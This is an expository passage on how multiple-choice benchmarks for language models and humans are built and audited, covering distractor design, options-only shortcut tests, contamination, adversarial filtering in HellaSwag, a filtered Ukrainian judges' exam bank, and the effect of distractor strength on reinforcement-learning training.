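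A medical exam question can describe a case in full and still be easy. For *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the text of 466 questions from the US exam for doctors and 370 from the exam for physician assistants, along with data on how difficult human candidates had found them. The model looked for patterns that separated easy questions from hard ones.

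In the easiest questions, all the details of the case point to the same answer. One describes a patient with fever, distant heart sounds, chest pain that eases when he leans forward, and a heart tracing typical of his disease. The findings identify the disease, so the question doesn't need to name it. It asks which tissue is injured, and the answer is the pericardium, the sac around the heart. In hard questions, the most striking detail suggests a wrong answer. One describes a very drowsy woman who has been drinking heavily. Her drowsiness suggests that she needs a breathing tube, but her gag reflex is intact, and the correct answer is to give fluids.

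How much a solver can gain by matching on a described case depends on the details. If every detail is typical of the answer, a solver can match the overall picture. But if the obvious association leads to a distractor, matching fails and only someone who weighs the details gets the question right. Definitions are not always giveaways either. According to the patterns for the physician-assistant exam, candidates did not always find it easy to match a near-textbook description to the right term, especially when the options were closely related.

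These patterns concern human candidates, and Xiong and colleagues did not test whether models answered the questions differently. They did ask models to judge the difficulty of new questions, with and without a written guide to the patterns. With the guide, all five commercial models were slightly or clearly less accurate at ranking the questions by difficulty on both exams. The researchers therefore present the patterns as hypotheses to test.

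### A better item and a better measurement

Rewriting a question's stem may improve the question without improving the test. Moore and Diana distinguish between finding a flaw, improving the question and improving the measurement, and each needs its own evidence. Even showing that a question has improved can be hard. In one study they review, ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall difference between 36 original questions and their revisions, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions.

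A confusing description can make an item harder even for people who know the subject, as a "none" option can, so lower scores alone don't show that the item measures knowledge better. Moore and Diana recommend paired experiments in which two versions of an item differ only in the flaw and test the same learning objective, and each learner sees one version. Both groups also answer the same set of unchanged questions, which puts their scores on the same scale.

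There seems to be no published test of current models on pairs of questions that have the same answer options but name a concept in one stem and describe it in the other. KLEAR and the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark include recent models but no such pairs. ObfusQAte has pairs, but its models are from 2024 and early 2025, and its descriptions also change the difficulty, the length and sometimes the facts.

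A suitable experiment would need three versions of each item, all with the same options:

- the original stem, which names the concept
- a stem that describes the concept and avoids the listed words
- a stem that names the concept and adds neutral detail until it is as long as the description

Experts would answer all the versions, with each expert seeing only one version of an item, and the researchers would discard items on which the description lowered the experts' scores. If models then did worse on the described stems than on the long named ones, shared wording would be the most likely explanation. The experiment would also need many items. If a model's result differs between two versions for 15% of 300 items, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 2.2 points, so a drop of three or four points could be due to chance.

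Researchers can also test the effect of names by moving them. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives every option a name and a description, then shifts each name to the next option, so that the correct name labels a wrong description. It counts how often the model follows the description and how often it follows the name. For comparison, one condition deletes the descriptions and another replaces the names with letters. In an osmosis item, the label "osmosis" might end up beside the description of diffusion. A model that chose this option would be relying on the name, and neither a longer text nor an unfamiliar situation could explain the mistake.

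## Do better wrong options force a model to understand the question?

The cucumber stem fixed only half of the osmosis item's problem, because a test-taker can still guess the key by ruling out absurd distractors. Better distractors can prevent much of this guessing. In one experiment, they more than halved how often models reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. But good distractors are hard to write, and the more tempting a wrong option is, the greater the risk that it is actually correct.

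A refined distractor is a wrong option that a writer has reworked to match the key in topic, form and vocabulary, so that only the tested concept separates them. It should express a mistake that people really make and be definitely wrong. Tian, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, similarly call for distractors that are plausible, parallel in form and different in meaning, and a key that nobody could reasonably dispute.

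### Concept inventories

The practice of building distractors from real mistakes comes from concept inventories, tests of whether students understand the basic ideas of a subject. Many are modeled on the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test by Hestenes and others that covers five ideas from Newtonian dynamics. Inventories in several sciences have shown that students who do well on ordinary class tests often struggle with conceptual questions. The worry about language models is much the same, that they may do well on benchmarks without understanding the questions.

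Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020) describe how they built two inventories for cybersecurity in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*. Each has 25 questions with five options. They began in 2014, expecting the job to be fairly easy, and were still validating the tests six years later. They worked in this order:

1. They asked 36 experts which concepts mattered most. After several rounds of ratings and comments, the experts settled on five, such as identifying likely targets and attackers.
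2. They wrote scenarios without any answer options. In one, Bob gets an email in the name of his manager, Alice, who is travelling. It says that the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications of a new product.
3. They interviewed 26 students for an hour each and had them think aloud about the scenarios. Some students said that Bob should simply email the document. Others wanted him to check that Alice had really written, but would then have let him send it unencrypted.
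4. They sorted the mistakes and found four patterns: overgeneralisations, confused concepts, biases and incorrect assumptions.
5. They turned the mistakes into distractors, then had experts and students try the questions.

In the luggage scenario, "email it" and "check, then email it unencrypted" are natural distractors because real students gave those answers. The interviews did not cover every test scenario, so Sherman and colleagues based some distractors on general misconceptions, such as the belief that encryption solves everything. They usually found two or three good distractors easily and struggled with the fourth.

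They now recommend a cheaper method, giving students the question without options and using their most popular wrong answers as the wrong options. They also tried this with paid online workers and got responses overnight. Many were gibberish, some of it from bots, but a question needs only four good wrong answers.

Their standard for a finished item is that an expert can easily pick the best answer, while a student who understands the concept poorly finds at least one distractor attractive. An expert should also be able to answer the stem without seeing any options.

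### The finished osmosis item

The stem is still "Sliced cucumber is salted and left for an hour. Why does a puddle form?", and these are the new options:

| Option | Mistake it expresses | Contains the root "salt" | Mentions water | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water moves out of the cells towards the saltier surface (key) | | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Water moves into the cells until they burst | Gets the direction of osmosis wrong | No | Yes | 8 |
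| Salt moves into the cells and pushes the water out | Thinks that salt takes the water's place | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Salt dissolves the cell walls and the contents leak | Thinks that salt eats away the cell | Yes | No | 9 |

The program that counts shared words still has no basis for choosing an option, since none contains "salted" or any other content word of the stem. A slightly better program would reduce words to their roots and match "salted" with "saltier" and "salt". Three options would then tie, so the program would guess among them and be right a third of the time. A writer could lower that to a quarter by using the same root in the remaining distractor, as in "Water moves from the salty surface into the cells until they burst".

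Word association also helps less, because three options now mention water and the fourth contains "leak". A model that has learned from recipes that salt draws water out of cucumbers can rule out the option in which water moves into the cells. But that fact fits the correct answer and "Salt moves into the cells and pushes the water out" about equally well, so choosing between them also requires knowing why the water leaves.

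The options still contain a convergence cue, like the one in the anesthetic item. Three options mention salt, three mention water, and three describe something leaving the cells. Only the key and "Salt moves into the cells and pushes the water out" have all three features, so a shrewd reader could narrow the choice to two without seeing the stem. A distractor saying that the salt draws moisture from the air would break the pattern, but it would be partly true in a humid kitchen.

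The three mistakes in the table are also guesses. Sherman and colleagues' method would be to ask students the cucumber question and see how they answer.

### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro applies the same idea to a whole benchmark. Its builders used a GPT model to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten, as Byun and Choi (2025) note in *D-GEN*. With ten options the chance score falls from 25% to 10%. Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker, their tool for finding faulty items, on both versions and tested the same ten models on each:

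| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the ten models | 79% | 63% |
| Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Items in which a "wrong" option is correct | 10% | 22% |
| Items found online | 45% | 24% |
| Items with a shortcut in the options | 12% | 12% |

Accuracy fell by 16 points, as the builders intended, but the share of items with implausible distractors or a second correct answer more than doubled. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", which is possible because an alpha particle lowers the number by two and a beta particle raises it by one, so one alpha and two betas cancel out. The model that wrote the distractors added "does not change", which means the same thing. The models split between the two options, so accuracy dropped for a reason unrelated to their knowledge of physics.

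The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from language models acting as judges. On items that people had also labelled, the best single judge agreed with the human annotator on 82% of the labels for writing errors. Always answering "no error" would have matched 74% of them.

The new distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. An item with nine distractors has more chances to include a bad one than an item with three. If 10% of MMLU items contain a distractor that is actually correct, and each distractor is equally likely to be the faulty one, the rate is about 3.5% per distractor. At that rate, about 27% of items with nine distractors would have this flaw, more than the 22% the judges found. The same calculation for implausible distractors gives about 20%, compared with the 17% they found. Adding so many options may have done more harm than having a model write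 them.

How much of the 16-point drop comes from distractors that test understanding? A rough calculation suggests that it is a small part:

- A model that scores 79% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest among four options would score about 75% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain about 4 points.
- If models that know the answer pick evenly between two correct options, the extra faulty items cost up to 6 points.
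- On MMLU, models scored 85% on items that appear online and 75% on the rest. Having fewer such items would cost about 2 points.

That leaves about 4 points. MMLU-Pro's builders also dropped easy questions and added harder ones, which may account for the rest.

The share of items with a shortcut in the options did not fall either. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the 12% on MMLU, but they should be rarer on MMLU-Pro. If three models guessed at random, at least two would pick the correct answer about 16% of the time with four options, but only about 3% of the time with ten. Real cues may therefore have become even more common.

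### New distractors for the same questions

A cleaner comparison changes only the distractors. Byun and Choi trained Llama 3.3 70B to write distractors for a given question and answer, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. They used it to replace all three distractors in every MMLU test question and tested 21 open models on both versions.

Accuracy fell by 5 points on average. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, given five solved examples, fell from 68.1% to 62.5%, and Gemma 2 27B fell from 75.1% to 65.9%. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94.

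The drop has two possible explanations. The old distractors may have contained cues that the new ones lack, since the new ones copy the key's format down to its capital letters and punctuation, or some of the new distractors may be correct. An automatic check rejects distractors that duplicate each other or overlap with the key, and human raters judged the options to be wrong. But Byun and Choi found a related fault in items where the key is "all of these". Their model sometimes wrote false options for these items, which makes the key wrong.

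They aimed to imitate the original distractors, so the small drop doesn't show how well distractors designed to block shortcuts could work. Researchers have also swapped the distractors in a Ukrainian judges' exam, which the next section covers.

### Pipelines that check their distractors

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests for narrow scientific specialties from a collection of about two million questions with answers. A language model turns each selected question into a multiple-choice item by writing three or four wrong options. Its instructions rule out trivial errors and clearly unrelated concepts, and require exactly one indisputably correct option.

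To check the result, the researchers gave 500 items to Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the wrong options 8.7 out of 10 for being hard to rule out from superficial cues and 7.9 for scientific plausibility. When they showed it only the options and a simplified question without the scientific context, it got 22% right, about what guessing gives with four or five options.

The 22% is good evidence that the options do not give away the correct answer. It is much weaker evidence about keyword matching, because the test removes part of the text that a model would match with the options. A simplified question may also lack facts that anyone would need to answer it. Gu and colleagues do not report the judge's score on the complete items, so how much the context changes the score is unknown.

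Three master's students also checked 50 chemistry items. They rated 92% as correct and found a faulty question, answer key or distractor in the rest. They judged only 70% relevant to the specialty.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) take more care over what each distractor should express. Their benchmark, *BizCompass*, has 14,855 business questions, some of them multiple-choice, and their guide to distractors lists fifteen types of error in five categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

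| Category | Types of error | Example of a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Common misconception; almost correct; opposite idea | Bond prices rise when interest rates rise |
| Procedural | Missing step; wrong order; misused rule | A rise from $80 to $100 is 20% (divides by the new price) |
| Calculation | Wrong sign; wrong unit; wrong order of operations | A loss of $5 million appears as a gain |
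| Logical | Correlation taken as cause; hasty generalisation; invalid logic | Advertising raised sales, because both went up |
| Cognitive bias | True but irrelevant; misleading number; fits a prior belief | A correct fact about the company that does not answer the question |

Two of these types work directly against shortcuts. When models see only the options, they often pick one that is true in itself. A distractor that is true but irrelevant counters this habit, because only the question shows why it is wrong. The misleading number uses an unrelated figure from the stem, so a model that chooses options resembling the stem will pick it. Haladyna would probably call some of these distractors tricks, as he did with Panama hats, and a trick can also mislead a careless expert.

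Hao and colleagues also score each question on whether it has one clear answer and whether people make known mistakes on it. Only questions that average at least 9 on the two scores become multiple-choice, and the rest stay open-ended. They require all options to have the same grammatical form and ban "all of the above" and "none of the above". At least two experts reviewed every item, and the researchers discarded any item the experts still disagreed on after two rounds of discussion. These rules are sensible, but Hao and colleagues did not run an options-only test or compare their distractors with plainer ones, so the effect on scores is unknown.

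Tian and colleagues compared two ways of writing reading-comprehension questions, though they tested people rather than language models. Their system, ReQUESTA, uses several language-model programs to plan, write and check questions, with fixed rules in between. GPT-5 wrote the other questions from a single prompt. Learners found ReQUESTA's questions harder, and those questions better separated strong readers from weak ones. Experts rated ReQUESTA's wrong options as more consistent in wording and more plausible, especially in questions that require inference.

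The second finding matters more than the first, because a confusing question would also be harder but would not normally separate good readers from poor ones any better. However, the two methods differ in much more than their wrong options, so the improvement may come from better question stems.

### Distractors in training

Developers also use multiple-choice questions to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each question many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct one. If the model reached the right option by luck or elimination, training reinforces the bad reasoning as well. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call this a spurious reward. They model the chance of picking the key despite flawed reasoning as

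(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, *λ* is how much the model relies on random guessing, and *s* is how strongly it otherwise favors the key, which is high when the distractors are weak. With four options, a *λ* of 0.4 and an *s* of 0.5, the model's chance of choosing the key without understanding the question is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4/4 = 40%. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers this only to 34%. Keeping four options but using stronger distractors that reduce *s* to 0.2 lowers it to 22%.

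To test the effect of strong distractors, Guo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro training questions down to the key and one distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by how often the model chose it when it answered wrongly. After training, they tested the models on questions with ten options:

| Distractors in the training questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest only | 49.4% | 39.9% |
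| One at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest only | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Training with weak distractors lowered scores by 3 and 7 points compared with randomly chosen ones, while the strongest raised them by less than a point. Models trained with the weakest distractors soon got many questions right on every attempt, and their answers grew shorter, apparently because they had learned to skip the reasoning. Training with all ten options worked best, partly because models do better when the training and test questions have the same number of options.

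The researchers then automated the search for strong distractors. A model proposes a new wrong option, and the model in training attempts the question. If the new option attracts more of the wrong answers than the weakest existing distractor, it replaces that distractor. After seven rounds on a set of medical exam questions, they trained the models as before. Training on the revised options instead of the originals raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2 7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

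They also measured spurious rewards, which are right answers reached through flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning, and people verified its judgements. In 200 annotated cases, the rate fell from 26% with weak distractors to 11% with the improved ones. Going from two options to ten lowered it by a similar amount, from 24.1% to 9.5%. This is the most direct evidence that distractors affect how a model gets to its answer. Even with the improved distractors, though, about one response in nine reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The two models tested are small and date from 2024.

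A distractor that misleads one model may not mislead another. Guo and colleagues found that training with the distractors that most attracted DeepSeek-V3.1 worked slightly worse than training with random ones. The same probably applies to tests. Student interviews reveal students' misconceptions, and a language model may make different mistakes.

### When the wrong option is right

Choosing distractors by how many answers they attract can select options that are also correct, because competent test-takers will pick them. Guo and colleagues counted how often this happened on 5,000 of the medical questions. Over 35,000 rounds, their generator produced 652 "wrong" options that meant the same as the correct answer, affecting 222 questions (4.4%). One question offered "thiamine" beside "vitamin B1", which is the same substance. A separate check for equivalent meaning caught these options, and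 the generator replaced them.

Such a check would also have caught "does not change" in MMLU-Pro. It would not catch an option that is true but means something different from the key, such as the one about juice from sliced cells in the cucumber item. The distractor about leaking contents in the finished item is wrong only because it attributes the leak to salt dissolving the cell walls, which salt does not do.

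Sherman and colleagues ran into the same problem with a question about a company that keeps its accounting network off the internet. Some of its computers have a switch that connects them to either the accounting network or the ordinary one, never both. The question asks which action this design best prevents. The intended answer is employees accessing the accounting server from home, and one wrong option was accessing the accounting network without authorization. Significantly more of the online workers who tried the question chose that wrong option than the intended answer.

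A popular distractor is not necessarily a fault, since concept inventories are meant to expose the wrong options that many students often prefer to the right one. But the result made the developers re-examine this distractor, and they decided it had some merit because the switch does help keep out intruders from the internet. They narrowed the option to unauthorised access by the user of one particular computer.

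The number of people who choose an option cannot show whether it is a good distractor or a second correct answer. If mainly weak test-takers choose it, it is probably a good distractor, but if the strongest choose it as often as the key, an expert should check whether it is also correct. The same comparison is possible with weak and strong models, as long as the strong ones have not memorised the key.

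Experts can disagree about a sound item too. When experts rejected one of Sherman and colleagues' keys, they had usually assumed something the question did not state. The developers usually fixed ambiguous items by adding detail to the scenario or the stem until only one answer was best. That makes the key easier to defend but also gives a model more words to match with the options.

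## Do repaired question banks hold up against stronger models?

Writing new distractors is slow and often introduces new faults. Filtering takes less work. A tester shows a model each item's options without the question and deletes the items that the model answers correctly. That model then scores near chance on the remaining items, but a stronger model may find cues that the first one missed. On a filtered bank of Ukrainian judges' exam questions, GPT-5.6 still chose the correct answer about half the time with the question hidden.

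### Adversarial filtering in HellaSwag

ARC's builders set aside whole questions that two simple programs could answer. *SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering, which keeps the question and replaces its wrong options. Each of SWAG's 113,000 questions describes an event and asks which of four endings comes next. The correct ending is the real next caption of a video, and a language model writes the wrong ones. The method has five steps:

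1. The language model writes many more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. A program splits the questions at random into two parts and trains a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, the program replaces the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
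5. People remove machine-written endings that seem realistic.

SWAG's filter relied on weak classifiers and soon failed. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. BERT scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the researchers also shuffled the words within each ending. The machine-written endings evidently differed from the real ones in word choice.

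The researchers then built HellaSwag with stronger tools, using OpenAI's first GPT model to generate the wrong endings and the larger version of BERT as the classifier. They took contexts from video captions and WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and produced 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6% and the larger BERT scored 47.3%.

Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how the filter would do against future models. They filtered a version of the WikiHow questions with the smaller BERT, and the larger BERT, which has about three times as many parameters, scored 63% on it. The larger BERT scored about 41% on the version it had filtered itself, before people checked the questions. They concluded that a stronger model does better but does not solve the task. In hindsight, the 22-point difference suggested that later models might solve it.

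Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) audited HellaSwag's 10,042 public validation questions in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the faults, and people checked a sample of the labels. Gemini labeled 85.1% of the questions as having utterly implausible wrong endings. One such ending tells car owners to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It labeled grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, but in the correct endings of only 24.1%.

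The researchers then removed the context. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and for 18% of the questions, all ten models in one comparison chose the correct ending. Qwen 2.5 32B was right about 92% of the time with the context and 70% without it. An unchanged choice doesn't prove that a model ignored the context, since a model that understood it would also keep the right ending. But a 70% score without the context means that the endings alone often reveal the correct answer.

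GoldenSwag, a later revision of HellaSwag, did not remove the cues either. Balepur and colleagues report that it cut the share of questions with more than one correct ending from 18% to 4%, but their tool BenchMarker still found a shortcut in 34% of GoldenSwag questions, compared with 31% of HellaSwag questions.

### The answer-bias study

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, blame contamination for high options-only scores, which they call answer bias. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B, for example, scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the endings alone and 89.2% with the context. The researchers examined three possible causes:

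- **Position.** Shuffling the options barely changed the scores. On ARC's Challenge questions, the average went from 38.4% to 38.2%.
- **Popularity.** A model might favour the key because it is a common phrase, whatever stands beside it. When the researchers replaced the distractors with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's options-only score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. Popularity therefore explains only part of the score.
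- **Contamination.** They trained Llama 2 7B on the test questions of 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. On 15 other subjects it rose only from 27.7% to 36.5%.

The training experiment shows that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but not that it produced the scores of the models as their developers released them. The drop after replacing the distractors could also occur if models infer the hidden question from the four options, since they would lose their clues. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that contamination explains the HellaSwag scores, partly because models often kept their wrong choices when the context was removed, and a model that had memorised the answers would not have made those mistakes.

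Cao and colleagues turned their explanation into a filter called OPD. It shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the correct answer in at least two of the four orders without seeing the question. To test it, they trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 HellaSwag questions and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU questions. OPD flagged 84.7% of the HellaSwag questions, and 76.4% of its flags were correct. However, the contaminated and clean questions came from different benchmarks, so OPD may partly have detected that the model had learned to recognise HellaSwag's machine-written endings.

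The researchers then ran OPD with all 17 models and deleted the flagged items. With the context restored, the models scored 22.8 points lower on average on the remaining HellaSwag questions. Strong models lost less on other benchmarks. Qwen2-72B's score fell by 12.5 points to 70.2% on MMLU and by 3.2 points to 92.6% on the ARC Challenge questions.

These drops probably overstate how much the cues had inflated scores. A model that guesses at random would pick the correct answer in at least two of four orderings of the options 26% of the time. If one model's flag was enough to delete an item, 17 independent guessers would delete 99% of a sound benchmark. Real models make similar choices, so they delete fewer items, but too little remained of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, for the researchers to use it. The filter also tends to remove easy items, whether or not they contain a cue. The researchers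 tested the same models that did the filtering, so the results don't show how a new model would do.

### The Ukrainian judges' exam

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tests a filter on models that were not used in the filtering. He ran the first experiments in August 2026 and added newer models in November. The questions come from a bank that a state commission publishes, with the official answers, for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. It has 11,990 usable items with four options each.

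One item asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. In English, the options are:

- exercise property rights in protected intellectual-property results
- dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- perform minor everyday transactions (key)
- perform various everyday transactions

"Minor everyday transactions" is the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code. Replacing one word with "various" produces a phrase that would not appear in any law, so a reader who knows the code could pick the correct answer without seeing the question.

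Simple strategies score low on this bank. Always choosing A gets 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words gets 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of the items, exactly one option had a word-for-word match, and it was the key 65.1% of the time. He reports a score of 12.8% for this method, counting every other item as wrong. Guessing on those items would raise the score to about 33%, so his figure understates how useful quotation from statutes is as a cue. Still, when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a small sample without seeing the questions, neither did clearly better on items whose key was a direct quotation.

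He filtered the bank in three steps:

1. He showed Haiku 4.5 the options of each item eight times, without the question and in a random order each time.
2. He deleted the item if Haiku picked the key at least five times. A random guesser would do so on 2.7% of items.
3. He kept the other items, provided that at least six of the eight replies contained a readable answer.

Haiku picked the correct answer in 38.3% of all attempts, and the cues were concentrated in a minority of items. It answered 1,419 items correctly all eight times, while random guessing would produce fewer than one such item. The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank.

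On these, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in November. A model would match GPT-5.6's score if it could identify the correct answer from the options on about 35% of the items and guessed on the rest.

The filter found cues that other models use. On a sample of 200 deleted items, eleven of the twelve other models in the August tests scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question. Most of these models scored near chance on the items that the filter kept. The filter therefore worked against models no better than Haiku at guessing from the options alone, but failed against the strongest models.

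### Correcting for position habits

A score above 25% does not always mean that a model has found a cue. If a model prefers the first option and the first option is often correct, it will beat chance without reading anything. Ovcharov corrects for this by subtracting the score that the model's position habit would earn by itself:

excess = options-only accuracy − Σ *p*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the model's answers that fall on position *j*, *k*ⱼ is the share of keys in that position, and the sum runs over the four positions.

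Llama 3.1 8B shows why the correction matters. It scored 29.2% on the kept items, more than most of the other models. But it answered A on 92% of them, B almost never, C on 7% and D on 1%. The keys were in those positions 29.0%, 24.5%, 24.1% and 22.3% of the time. Its habit alone would therefore earn

0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

With unrounded shares, the result is 0.287. The excess is 0.292 − 0.287 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so the model was getting almost nothing from the options.

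These are the results for some of the models. The figures for deleted items come from the sample of 200, which the November models were not tested on.

| Model | Deleted items, options only | Kept items, options only | Expected from position habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (November) | – | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (November) | – | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
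| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (November) | – | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5% | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Nova Pro | 64.5% | 23.2% | 24.6% | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (did the filtering) | 80.0% | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov checked the correction by moving the key of each of 400 kept items into each position in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one position. Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong position preference, with 12.2% accuracy when the key came first and 65.0% when it came last. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, and its accuracies added up to 201%.

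### What the stronger models may be using

The most likely explanation is that stronger models have more legal knowledge. Across eleven models, those that scored higher with the question visible also tended to score higher without it (a correlation of 0.92). When Ovcharov measured ability on the deleted items, so that the two scores came from different questions, the correlation was 0.81. Most of the correlation comes from GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6, since the other nine models scored within about three points of each other without the question.

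This makes it harder to call the high options-only scores cheating. Recognising "minor everyday transactions" as the wording of the code takes legal knowledge, though a model can do it without working out which rule answers the question. Ovcharov did not ask the models to guess the hidden questions, so he could not tell whether they were recognising real law or inferring the question.

The models might also have memorised the bank, which has been public since July 2024. To test this, he hid one distractor in each of 406 items and asked the models to reproduce it. Nobody can derive a distractor's wording from the law, so a close match suggests the model has seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the bank. But among the kept items in this test, they were no more likely to find the key without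 the question on those whose distractor they had reproduced. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the bank's publication, had an excess of only 1.2 points. It is also a weaker model, so that comparison can't separate memory from ability.

Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its options-only score on 400 kept items from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be random variation. With the question visible, the same request raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant gain. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length and still scored near chance without the question.

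### Is there a second case?

The result comes from one author, one question bank and one filtering model. Ovcharov had no human baseline, so we don't know how well Ukrainian lawyers would do with only the options. If they also scored around 40%, the cues would come from how people write such exams and would not be peculiar to language models. He recommends filtering with several models from different companies but did not test this.

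In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, then tested whether the model had still learned about them. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to such threats, on which choosing the longest option scores 46%. They gave three open models the answer options without the questions and deleted the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868.

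The paper reports no options-only score on the kept questions for any model outside the filter, so this does not count as a second case of a filter failing. The paper does allow a rough check on the three models used for filtering. The first column comes from the paper, and the second comes from subtracting the 405 deleted questions from each model's correct answers.

| Filtering model | All 1,273 questions, options only | The 868 kept questions, options only |
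|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | about 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | about 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | about 27% |

All three models still scored above 25% without seeing the questions, because a question was kept if even one of them missed it. A stronger model would probably find more cues. When shown the questions, the researchers' model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on the deleted ones and 43.2% on the kept ones. This is consistent with the deleted questions containing cues, but they may also have been easier.

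The closest thing to a second case comes from reading comprehension. Eltahir and colleagues filtered QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, by deleting questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. Eight models not used in the filtering lost an average of 56% of their accuracy when the passage was missing. All the models in the study scored between 70% and 96% with the passage, so these eight must have averaged between 31% and 42% without it, which is above the 25% expected by chance. They still saw the question, so general knowledge may have helped them as much as cues did.

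### New distractors, and scores below chance

Ovcharov also tried to repair items by replacing their distractors. In one experiment, he used correct answers to other questions from the same legal field, matched for type and length, so every option stated real law. Sonnet 4.6's options-only score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. Cao and colleagues had borrowed wrong options from other questions, which lowered Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU only to 35.3%, perhaps because a wrong option often still looks wrong next to a different correct answer.

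A score below chance is also a defect because the options still carry information about the key, as they did on ARC's Challenge set. Guessing among the three options Sonnet didn't choose would score about 28%, only slightly above chance, though Ovcharov calls the repaired set as exploitable as the original. A better strategy may exist. When he chose replacement distractors that resembled the question, the three distractors also resembled each other, and the key became the odd one out. Choosing replacements that resembled the key reversed the cue. He found no rule for choosing replacements that brought the score to 25%.

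The larger problem is that such a set is unfair to some models, and the filtered bank has the same fault. Haiku missed the key in all eight attempts on about 43% of the kept items, whereas a random guesser would do so on 10%, so one of the distractors must attract Haiku on many of these items. Ten of the twelve other models in the August tests chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were independent. These models are therefore drawn towards the same wrong options, and their scores on the filtered bank may be too low even when they can see the question. GPT-5.6 chose the same option as Haiku only 35% of the time, so it is less affected.

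In a third experiment, Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 items and a second model checked that they were wrong. When shown only the options, Sonnet then scored 38.1%, compared with 27.4% on the original versions. A model may recognise its own writing, which would make these distractors easy for it to reject, but the sample is small and the difference could be due to chance. Test designers can easily avoid the risk by not letting a model write distractors for a test that its own family will take.

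### Options that point to the stem

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law exams from the University of Zurich, passed the options-only test without any filtering. Its multiple-choice items put numbered legal statements in the stem, and the options indicate only which statements are correct, such as "i and iii" or "none of the statements".

They generated these items with a program. For each stem, it picked two to five statements from the original exam, worked out the correct combination, and drew the wrong options at random from all the other combinations. It also balanced the position of the correct answer. Drawing the wrong options at random avoids one cause of convergence, the cue in the anesthetic item.

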